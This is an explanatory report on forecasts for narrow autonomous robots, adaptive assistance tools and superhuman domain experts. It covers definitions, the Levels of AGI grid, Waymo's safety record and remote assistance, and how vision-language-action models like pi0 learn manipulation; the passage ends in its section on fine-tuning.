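# Narrow autonomous robots, adaptive assistance tools and superhuman domain experts: what AI is expected to deliver soon, and when

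## Narrow AI, autonomy and superhuman skill: what the forecasts mean

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence concern when it will reach human level, meaning that machines can do nearly everything people can. Others concern more limited systems, which could arrive earlier and be useful on their own. Three kinds appear often. Autonomous robots do one kind of physical job with no person at the controls, as Waymo's driverless taxis already do in several American cities. Adaptive assistance tools measure how a user is doing and adjust their help during the task. For example, a tutoring program might choose the next exercise based on a pupil's mistakes. Superhuman domain experts outperform the best human specialists in a field. The clearest current example is mathematics, where language models now prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

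All of these descriptions use words that people define loosely. "Autonomous robots by 2030" could come true under one definition of "autonomous" and fail under another, so nobody can score the forecast without first settling the definition. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an argument against building general AI, treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate properties. A system can be very capable but narrow, general but dependent on constant human oversight, or autonomous within a small scope. Humans combine all three properties, which may be why people confuse them.

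### Two meanings of "narrow"

A chess engine such as Stockfish is a narrow system, built to play chess and unable to do anything else. A general language model that excels at mathematics can also write code, translate and answer questions about tax. Calling that model superhuman at mathematics is a narrow claim about a general system, because it leaves open what else the model can do.

People often confuse these meanings. Some take "narrow" to mean a simple, specialised program, while others see a general model excel at one task and assume it is comparably skilled at everything else. Narrowness of competence is the more useful sense for forecasting because it determines what has to be tested. A *narrow system* is therefore one that is competent in one bounded kind of task, whether or not the model inside it is general. A warehouse robot that runs on a general vision-and-language model counts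 as narrow if lifting boxes is all it can do reliably.

### Autonomy and the operating domain

The International Organization for Standardization's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". It defines a robot as a programmed mechanism with "a degree of autonomy", so robots can be more or less autonomous. A draft revision, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), classes an arm that a person steers from a distance as a "robotic device" rather than a robot. This distinction matters when judging demonstrations, because a film of a machine folding shirts can look the same whether software or a hidden operator moves the arms.

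A claim that a robot is autonomous depends heavily on what its "intended tasks" are, and the car industry has a way to specify them. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering association's standard vocabulary, uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system should work, such as places, weather, time of day, and kinds of road and traffic. One of its examples is a driverless truck that collects parts at a seaport and takes them by a prescribed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away, in daylight only. Such a truck might run for years with nobody at the wheel and still be unable to take a different road, so a description of it as autonomous is incomplete without the route and the hours. The shorter term *operating domain* covers the same idea for all robots.

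SAE's levels of driving automation run from 0 (none) to 5 (full). A Level 3 system needs a person ready to take over on request. Level 4 and 5 systems do all the driving and, if something fails, get the vehicle into a safe state by themselves. A Level 4 system works only within a limited operating domain, while a Level 5 system can drive anywhere on the road that a typically skilled person reasonably could. The levels describe what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, and SAE holds that no practical set of tests could establish a level conclusively. Forecasters therefore can't infer from a Level 4 label how often the vehicle gets stuck.

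When it does get stuck, people can help in two ways. In remote driving, which roboticists usually call teleoperation, a person somewhere else brakes and steers in real time. SAE does not count this as automation. In remote assistance, the vehicle keeps driving itself and a person gives it information or advice. For example, if a car stops for a large object in its lane, an assistant can look through the car's cameras, see that the object is an empty bag, and tell the car to proceed.

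SAE avoids the word "autonomous", in part because it obscures how far a vehicle relies on outside help for important functions. The word is probably too well established to drop, but a claim of autonomy should include the operating domain and how much help people give within it. Makers can then raise the degree of autonomy by widening the domain or reducing the help. Two fleets could both qualify as Level 4 even if the cars in one need advice once a month and the cars in the other need it every ten minutes, but their wage bills would be very different.

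### Better than whom, at what, and under which limits

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) lists four things "superhuman" might mean: better than the average person, better than the average expert, better than any individual, or better than humanity's entire collective ability. A contest that the research group Epoch AI ran at MIT in 2025 shows how much the choice matters. About forty strong mathematics students and subject experts, in eight teams, had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 problems from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics questions. According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, the average team solved 19% of the problems and OpenAI's o4-mini model solved 22%, but 35% were solved by at least one team. The model therefore beat the average team but not the teams' combined result, which slightly favours the humans because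 they had eight attempts at each problem and the model had one. o4-mini is long obsolete, but each new model raises the same question of which human figure to use.

A claim of superhuman skill also has to specify the task, and the usual mistake is to treat skill at part of a job as skill at the whole job. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured "experimental research taste", which is how well a researcher chooses experiments and interprets the results when given a fixed problem in AI research. The model being tested only proposed experiments. A separate AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code and ran them. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same arrangement, at least two on each of eight tasks, and the best human attempt on each task was the standard for comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single high-end AI chip, within 120 hours of clock time.

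On average, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time that the best expert needed for the same score (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37), and a run cost about a thirtieth as much as a human attempt. However, the test did not cover programming or deciding which problems deserve study, and its tasks had quick feedback and answers that were easy to verify. The "best expert" was also the best of a few recruits, which is a lower bar than the best in the world. Measured by the computing-time ratio, the leading models' advantage has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, but Jaffe and Sherburn found a doubling every 14.6 months and no acceleration when they measured the quality of the final result regardless of computing time.

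Results also depend on the limits set on time, tools and cost. *PaperBench* (2025) had AI systems and human experts replicate published AI research from scratch. OpenAI's o1 model led in the early hours, but the humans overtook it after 24 hours, so a test that ended on the first afternoon would have had a different winner. Both the MIT contestants and the experts in *TasteVal* had to work without AI help, which made the experiments cleaner, but fewer and fewer professionals work that way.

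*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, says testers should report, at a minimum, how long the human participants had and what resources they could use. Too little time or weak incentives will make people look worse than they are, just as careless prompting does for a model. Older claims of superhuman performance often didn't meet this standard. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined tests of language understanding and found flaws that favoured the machines or made the comparison unfair. It concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance, and no good evidence of human superiority either.

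*Superhuman* means better than the best human specialists on a stated task under stated conditions. Matching a typical professional is a lower standard, but it may well be the one that matters to a business deciding what to buy.

### The Levels of AGI grid

*Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), is the best-known attempt to put skill and breadth on one chart. It proposed a grid to replace arguments about whether a system "is" artificial general intelligence (roughly, as capable as a person at most tasks). The rows measure performance against people who have the relevant skill, and the columns separate narrow systems from general ones. The paper is now a historical document, and the examples below are its own, from 2023.

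| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | not applicable | Calculator software | Crowds of human workers online |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
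| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet |

AlphaFold, in the bottom row, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, and Morris and colleagues rated it above the world's top scientists at that one task. Superhuman narrow AI already had several examples in 2023, when no general system had got past the first level. This gives some support to the idea that narrow superhuman skill can come well before general competence.

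Robots fit the grid awkwardly because its general column covers only non-physical tasks. A car that could drive itself anywhere would probably be at Level 4 or 5 in the narrow column. Autonomy has a separate scale, on which AI serves as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or independent agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels of autonomy possible but doesn't make them desirable. Adaptive assistance tools stay at the lower levels on purpose. For example, a tutor able to do all of a pupil's homework should still leave it to the pupil. "Levels of AGI", the paper that introduced the grid, leaves open whether the people AI is compared with may use tools, and suggests that it depends on the task. For a self-driving car, it suggests that the informative comparison is with a person who has modern driver-assistance technology.

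Critics have mostly objected to the columns. The compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that the grid treats generality as all-or-nothing. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they instead propose five grades of generality, the highest being a system that can handle every human cognitive task. A more practical problem is that Morris and colleagues deliberately offered no test for placing a system in a row. Three years later, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing tests still lack robust comparisons with human performance.

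### Drexler's services

Separate forecasts for narrow systems are most useful if those systems arrive before general-purpose AI. If a general-purpose machine came first, it could presumably do the narrow jobs too, and one date would nearly suffice. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) gave a reason to expect narrow systems first. He expected AI to develop as a growing range of services, each with a bounded task. Much writing at the time imagined advanced AI as a single agent that rewrites itself to become more and more intelligent, but Drexler thought high-level services would precede any such agent.

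The argument starts from how people build AI. Research and development consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as designing training methods, designing chips and testing products, and none of them requires universal competence. Engineers can automate these tasks one at a time. Each automated task speeds up the rest, so progress could become very fast without any system modifying itself. This process produces more task-focused systems. General ability then belongs to the whole collection of systems, which includes those that develop new services.

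Drexler's main example was translation. A translation system takes in text, produces text and then stops. Deep knowledge of history, chemistry or psychology would improve the result, but a system optimised for quality and efficiency would still use all its computation for translating. A system can therefore have enormous knowledge and a small role. Drexler describes services as delivering "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times".

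If this is right, then driving, surgery, translation and theorem proving each need their own forecast, because each has its own data, tests, costs and customers. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, called the ideas important but doubted many of the conclusions. A single large language model can now translate, program and answer medical questions, whereas Drexler had emphasised combinations of more specialised components. Yet companies still adapt these models to particular tasks and sell them that way, so the forecasting question remains.

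### How the systems learn, and which date a forecast gives

A *foundation model* is a large model that developers train on broad data, such as text and images from across the web, and then adapt to particular jobs. This is why many narrow systems are now built on the same kind of general model.

*Imitation learning* trains a system to reproduce recorded human actions. A person might guide a robot arm through a task hundreds of times while cameras record, and the system learns which movement goes with which view. In *reinforcement learning*, the system tries different actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards actions that led to higher rewards. The system can surpass its makers because nobody has to know the best answer in advance, though its makers still need a way to compute the reward.

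A *median forecast* is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. Half the probability lies later, perhaps decades later, so a median of 2030 doesn't mean the forecaster is confident the event will happen by then. A group's median is usually the middle answer among its members. One new input can change a median considerably. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate of research taste into an existing forecasting model, the model's median date for artificial superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They called the substitution naive, and it assumes that the recent trend continues.

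Even a careful median is of little use if the event is vague, and forecasts tend to confuse three events. For a laundry-folding robot, the *first demonstration* is when it folds a basket of clothes unaided in front of witnesses. The *first paying use* is when a hotel pays for the folding because the work is worth the price. *Common use* is when most hotels that could have such a robot do have one. Morris and colleagues based their levels on the first event. A system that can do the task qualifies even if it hasn't been deployed, because law and custom may delay deployment for reasons unrelated to ability. That is a reasonable way to classify technology, but it is rather misleading for anyone planning around it. They conceded part of this problem when they rated the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert" but noted that it might be only "Competent" in practice, since most people found it hard to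 prompt well.

The gaps between these dates vary widely. Software can go from demonstration to millions of users in weeks, but robots have to be manufactured, installed and maintained, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks has long argued takes far longer than enthusiasts expect. "Near-term" has no agreed length, but a workable definition is the period of about five years to the end of 2031. A first demonstration of a new robot skill within that period is often likely, but common use of the skill by then is much less certain.

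## Robots that travel on their own: cars, delivery robots and machines in remote places

Driverless taxis have the fullest public record of any autonomous robot. Waymo, the largest American operator, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Its cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. But they have blocked junctions across San Francisco, and since November 2026 they have not been allowed to drive themselves on California's freeways.

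### From sensors to steering

Suppose a driverless car is following a cyclist, and a parked van blocks the lane ahead of them. Several times a second, the car's software works through five steps.

The first is sensing. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar (Jacobs, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*). Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, radar is good at measuring speed, and cameras pick up colours and signs. The software combines their data into a description of the scene, such as a stationary van 40 metres ahead and a cyclist 20 metres ahead moving at 15 km/h.

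Next the car has to locate itself. Satellite positioning can be off by several metres among tall buildings, and a lane is only about 3.5 metres wide. The software therefore compares sensor readings with a detailed map made in advance, and adjusts its estimate of the car's position until the kerbs and walls line up. This can locate the car to within about ten centimetres.

Next, the software predicts what the cyclist will do, giving each likely path a probability, say 20% for stopping behind the van and 80% for swinging out around it. In the planning step it compares possible paths for the car, scoring each for collision risk, legality, comfort and progress. Overtaking scores badly because the cyclist will probably need the same space, while slowing down delays the car by only a few seconds. Finally, the control step turns the chosen path into steering and braking, and corrects any drift.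 The cycle then starts again with new measurements, so the software can quickly correct a wrong guess about the cyclist.

Engineers once wrote much of this by hand, as rules for what to do when a certain type of object came within a certain distance. Neural networks took over sensing first, because nobody could write rules for recognising a cyclist in every light and from every angle. They later took over prediction and much of planning. Some developers now train a single network that takes in sensor data and outputs a path. It can use details that a list of objects leaves out, such as a cyclist's glance over the shoulder.

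Much of the training is imitation learning from recorded human driving. Good drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. A small error can take the car into an unfamiliar position, where its next error is likely to be larger. Developers respond by adding simulated mistakes to the training data and by using reinforcement learning with penalties for collisions. Finding the cause of a mistake is also harder in a single large network than in a system made of separate parts, which is one reason to keep independent safety checks around the network.

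### The edge of the operating domain

A robotaxi's operating domain usually consists of mapped streets in particular cities, with limits on weather and road type. The operator can change it overnight. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car encountered an impassable flood on a road with a 40 mph limit. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that the software could slow for standing water on faster roads without stopping. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day. The recall that followed covered 3,791 vehicles and mostly involved a software update, since Waymo owns the whole fleet.

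A self-driving car can run into trouble at the edge of the domain it is qualified for. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101, near the Golden Gate Bridge. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes how the car stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it. After more than two minutes, a fifth swerved into a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

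A Level 4 system can usually reach a safe state on a quiet street by stopping, but a stationary car on a freeway is a hazard, so there the system must also be able to reach a safe place to stop.

### When a car asks for help

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm what the car should do. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, requests for confirmation spiked, creating a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area.

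Queues like this can form suddenly. A team that can answer ten requests a minute copes well with nine, but if twelve arrive every minute, the queue grows by two cars a minute, and each waiting car may be stopped in a junction. A small team can normally serve a large fleet because one car's difficulty has little to do with another's, but a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same difficulty at once.

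More staff would have solved only part of the problem. The outage also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car can't receive advice without a connection. Stanford CIS pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing them might have required moving certain cars first, which is difficult if staff treat each car as a separate case.

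Under SAE's definitions, these cars were autonomous because nobody else was steering or braking, but under ISO's, a car waiting for human intervention was not. It seems fairest to say that each car was autonomous on ordinary days, but that the fleet depended on people when many cars met the same problem at once. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, compared the confirmation request to a debugging feature that engineers would normally hope to make unnecessary before large-scale deployment. Waymo described the request as a precaution from its early days and said it would give the cars information about regional outages so they could proceed more decisively.

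Human advice can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and sent a remote agent in Michigan a query asking whether the bus had active signals. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to federal investigators' preliminary findings reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and there was no crash.

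### What companies disclose about remote staff

All this was remote assistance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that its agents answer specific requests, do not watch the cars continuously, and give advice that the software can reject. In February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which drove more than four million miles a week. If all 70 agents were busy every minute of the week, the fleet would get about one minute of human attention for every six miles driven. The true amount could be far lower, but Waymo doesn't publish it.

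*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, presents the answers of seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, to questions about their remote staff. All seven refused to say how often staff step in. About half of Waymo's remote agents work overseas, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. A signal takes about 250 milliseconds to travel between a car and an overseas agent, compared with 150 milliseconds for an agent in the United States. That delay probably matters little when an agent is helping a stationary car, but it would matter a great deal if the agent were steering.

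Teleoperation, or remote driving, is rarer. Tesla told Markey's office that its staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo says it does not use remote driving. Some of its American staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, but *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (The Star, 2026) reports that this had happened only in training.

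The missing rate of human intervention matters for safety, and Brooks expects it to determine whether robotaxis make money. He includes interventions by gig workers, whom Waymo pays around $20 to visit a stuck car and fix something minor, such as a door that a passenger left open.

### The safety record

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its cars with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers on comparable roads. The rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 95% lower, and the rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians was 93% lower. The injury count includes any crash in which someone was hurt, whoever was at fault and whether or not the injured person was in the Waymo.

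Companies must report even minor robotaxi crashes to the federal government, while human drivers often report nothing, so the study focuses on injuries and airbag deployments. The human rate comes from police reports and traffic volumes in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers weight it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busier districts have more crashes. They also raise the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. This adjustment favours Waymo, but the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74% without it. Airbag deployments, which are not adjusted for underreporting, were 82% lower.

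Critics still have reasons for caution, and Zipper (2026) collected many of them in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, objected that Waymo controls which data it releases and that its cars had mostly driven on slow urban streets. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University noted that the cars are empty for about half of their mileage in California, which leaves fewer people inside to injure. He also argued that the mileage count should restart after each major software update, since miles driven by an old version are weak evidence of how safe a new one is. Missy Cummings of George Mason University asked how much of the safety comes from remote staff.

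The point about empty cars is weaker than it looks, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside and pedestrians get hurt either way. The worry about software updates is stronger, because Waymo pools data from different software versions to get enough miles for reliable statistics, and the average could hide a recent deterioration for some time.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides a check on Waymo's safety data from outside the company. The study, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, the researchers took 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and kept the 22% that a human driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes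 in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same cities. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The study relied on Waymo's own mileage figures and could not calculate rates for other companies because they didn't volunteer theirs. Jacobs reports that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human crashes, so lower speeds may explain part of the difference in severity. The human benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo's cars therefore appear safer than the average driver on the city streets where they work, but the evidence doesn't yet show how they compare with a sober, attentive driver.

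In most of the crashes that remain, another vehicle hits the Waymo from behind. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and 48 were of this kind. Waymo's own figures fit this pattern, with injury crashes at intersections down 96% but front-to-rear crashes down only 48%. When a Waymo may have contributed to a crash, it had usually stopped in a bad place or for too long.

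### How many miles would settle the question of deaths

Deaths are so rare that even 271 million miles of driving are too few to show how the cars compare. Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is then e^(−rn). Setting that chance at 5% gives rn = ln 20, or about 3. After n miles without a death, one can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

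The American road death rate was 1.26 per 100 million miles in 2023. Showing that a robotaxi is no worse than that would take about 240 million miles without a death. Human driving has since become safer, so the required distance has grown. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, which raises the distance to about 273 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the rate for early 2026 at 0.99, which raises it to just over 300 million.

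Waymo's total is close to those figures, but Zipper counted two fatal crashes in its first 127 million miles or so. Waymo was not directly responsible for either. The resulting rate of 1.6 per 100 million miles is higher than the human rate, but two crashes are too few for a reliable comparison. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 5.7, so the cars could be several times safer than human drivers or several times more dangerous. The two crashes also raise the required mileage from 273 million to roughly 570 million.

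The comparison is also slightly unfair to Waymo. The national rate divides deaths by the miles of all vehicles, while Waymo's count includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. In September 2025, for example, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo, and the collision threw him into the path of another car. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). On the other hand, the national rate includes fast roads that Waymo's cars have mostly avoided, which makes human drivers look worse. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will need around two billion miles. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

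### Freeways, school buses and near misses

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reported at the time that Pierre Kreitmann, one of the company's engineering directors, said collisions there would be more severe and that construction and police activity could look different. Construction soon caused problems, and Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026. In June it filed a recall that described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed work zones.

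It resumed later in the year, and the problem returned. On 5 November three Waymos drove into a closed construction area on US 101. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city that had them. Rides on city streets continued, and *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) counted driverless service in 15 metropolitan areas.

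The ban is consistent with the safety figures, because the published comparison leaves out freeways. Waymo also said the construction incidents on US 101 caused no collisions or injuries, and crash rates don't count a car that drives through a work zone and happens to hit no one. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) makes a similar objection about cars that block emergency vehicles or pass school buses.

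It can be hard to confirm that a repair to a self-driving car has worked. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they had driven past stopped school buses. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that federal regulators opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the software update had fixed the fault, since most of the incidents came after it.

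### Tesla, China and driverless trucks

Other operators are much harder to judge. Tesla removes nearly all the important details from its federal crash reports, including the account of what happened. Regulators opened an investigation into its Cybercab a day after it launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, had driven more than 118 million driverless miles by February 2026, a scale comparable to Waymo's, but China publishes no crash data. Understanding AI reports that the whole Apollo Go fleet in Wuhan stalled at once in April 2026, as had happened in San Francisco. Some cars stopped on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

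Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as beginning to roll out in America, typically with support from remote staff. A truck that shuttles between two depots has a simple operating domain, because its operator can study every mile of the route. But much of that route is freeway, where construction zones cause problems and stopping in a lane is dangerous. A loaded truck also takes much longer to brake than a car, so its sensors have to identify hazards from further away.

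### Mines, pavements, air and water

Mining companies used driverless vehicles long before taxi companies did. Komatsu's autonomous haul trucks began commercial service at a Chilean copper mine in 2008. Mines avoid much of the difficulty of city driving because their owners can adapt the surroundings to the trucks. They can keep the public out, map every road, and fit every other vehicle with a transmitter that sends its position to the trucks.

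Pavement delivery robots move among the public at low speed. A 40 kg robot at walking pace has roughly one four-thousandth of the kinetic energy of a two-tonne car at 50 km/h. It can usually stop within a short distance and wait, and its mistakes are more likely to inconvenience people than to kill them. Kerbs, snow and road crossings cause more trouble than predicting what pedestrians will do.

Delivery drones avoid most obstacles by flying over them. Zipline has flown medical supplies to clinics in Rwanda since 2016, originally dropping them by parachute so the aircraft did not have to land. But a drone cannot just stop when something fails. It needs enough battery and a clear place to land, so wind, payload and the buildings below limit where and when it can fly.

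Underwater robots often have to operate autonomously. Radio waves fade quickly in seawater, which rules out satellite positioning and ordinary remote control. Sound travels much further but carries little data. An inspection vehicle therefore either trails a cable, through which a person can steer it, or navigates alone. A vehicle navigating alone estimates its position from its own motion, often using sonar to measure its speed over the seabed. Errors in this estimate accumulate, so a vehicle with an error of 0.1% of distance travelled would be ten metres off after ten kilometres. It can correct its position by surfacing for a satellite fix or by following the pipeline it is inspecting.

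Military drones face similar conditions when an enemy jams their satellite and radio signals. Some compare camera images with stored maps to find their way, and some can keep following a target that an operator chose before the link failed. Both abilities are forms of autonomous navigation, which is a separate function from choosing what to attack, and a drone may have one without the other.

### Why travel forgives small errors

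Robots that travel can tolerate small errors in position. A car two metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has about 75 centimetres to spare on each side, so an error of ten centimetres does no harm, and the software can correct it after the next measurements. The aim is to avoid touching anything except the road. When the software's estimates are uncertain, slowing down usually gives it more time.

Handling objects requires contact, which removes most of that margin. A plug may fit its socket with a fraction of a millimetre to spare. If the arm and socket together give way by one millimetre for every 50 newtons of force, pushing two millimetres too far produces 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10 kg load. The plug may tilt, jam or slip in the gripper, so the next attempt starts from a different position. The robot's hand may also hide the plug from its camera. Stopping is less useful too, because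 a tilted jug keeps pouring until the robot tips it back.

The cars that entered work zones and passed school buses made errors of interpretation. They accurately followed paths they should not have been on, so more precise steering would not have helped.

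## How robots learn to handle objects

Factories deal with contact mainly by keeping everything in its place. An engineer programs an arm with a list of positions, clamps hold each part in the same spot, and the arm repeats its movements. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot capabilities, gives the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. If a frame arrives two centimetres to one side, the weld misses the joint by two centimetres. Early assembly-line robots also could not adapt to worn tools or unexpected obstacles (Gaba, Rana and colleagues, 2026, *A Comprehensive Review of Generative Physical Artificial Intelligence*).

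A camera partly solves this problem. It can measure how far a part has moved, so the software can shift the programmed path by the same amount. That works for rigid objects, but a crumpled towel has no single position to measure. It can lie in endlessly many shapes, and nobody can program the right first grip for each. Robots that fold towels therefore learn from examples. Many use a *vision-language-action model*, a foundation model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

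### Training a vision-language-action model

A well-documented example is π0, a model from the Californian company Physical Intelligence. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) built it on PaliGemma, an open model with three billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that had already learned from images and text on the web. PaliGemma can find a mug on a crowded table and match it to the word "mug", but its output is text, so they added a smaller network of 300 million parameters, called the action expert, which takes in the robot's joint angles and outputs movements.

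The training data came mostly from teleoperation. Typically an operator moves a pair of light arms by hand and the robot's arms copy them, while the system records the camera images, the joint angles and the operator's commands. π0 learned from more than 10,000 hours of robot data. The company's own recordings covered 68 tasks on seven types of robot, and the team added public data from other laboratories. A one-armed robot needs fewer numbers to describe its position than a two-armed robot on wheels, so the team padded the shorter lists of numbers with zeros and trained one model on data from all the robots.

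Difficult tasks such as folding laundry made up a large share of the recordings. To keep them from dominating, the team gave each combination of task and robot a weight of n^0.43, where n is its number of examples. A combination with a hundred times as many examples as another therefore had only about seven times the weight.

These recordings contain no measurements of touch. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, a roboticist who designed a set of household challenges said he had expected that robots would need force sensors to turn a key and spread peanut butter. Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras, after operators had demonstrated each task many times.

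### Action chunks and flow matching

π0 predicts 50 movements at once, a sequence known as an *action chunk*. For a robot that receives 50 commands a second, one chunk covers one second. Predicting the movements together keeps them consistent, whereas a model that chooses each one separately can waver between two ways of doing the task. The robot needn't finish a chunk before the model looks again. Physical Intelligence's later model π0.7 carries out only the first 15 or 25 movements and then predicts a new chunk from fresh images.

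People do the same task in different ways, which complicates training such a model. Suppose a glass stands between the robot's hand and a spoon, and half the operators reach around it on the left and half on the right. A model trained only to minimise its average error will predict a path in the middle, which goes through the glass.

*Flow matching* avoids this by starting with random movements and adjusting them step by step into something an operator might have done. Different random starts can lead to different movements, so the model can learn both the left and right routes without blending them. Image generators often use a closely related method called diffusion.

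To train the model, the software takes a recorded chunk A and some random noise ε of the same size, and mixes them in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recording. The network v sees the mixture and the observation o, which consists of the images, the instruction and the joint angles. It has to predict the direction from the noise to the recording, A − ε. Training reduces the average of the squared error:

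‖v(A^τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

(Black and colleagues print the difference as ε − A, but their method for generating movements requires the opposite sign, which is used here.) For instance, if one recorded joint angle is 10 degrees and the noise is 2, the halfway mixture is 6 and the correct direction is 8. When the robot is working, there is no recording, so the model starts with noise and takes ten steps, each adding a tenth of the predicted direction. If it predicts 8 every time, the angle goes from 2 to 10.

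With the glass in the way, the first predictions point somewhere between the two routes. As the steps continue, the movements start to resemble one route more than the other, and later predictions lead further towards that route.

### Fine-tuning and practice

After this broad training, π0 could do many tasks at a basic level. For each difficult task, the team then fine-tuned it by training it further on carefully chosen demonstrations of that task. The simplest tasks needed about five hours of demonstrations, and the most complex needed 100 or more.

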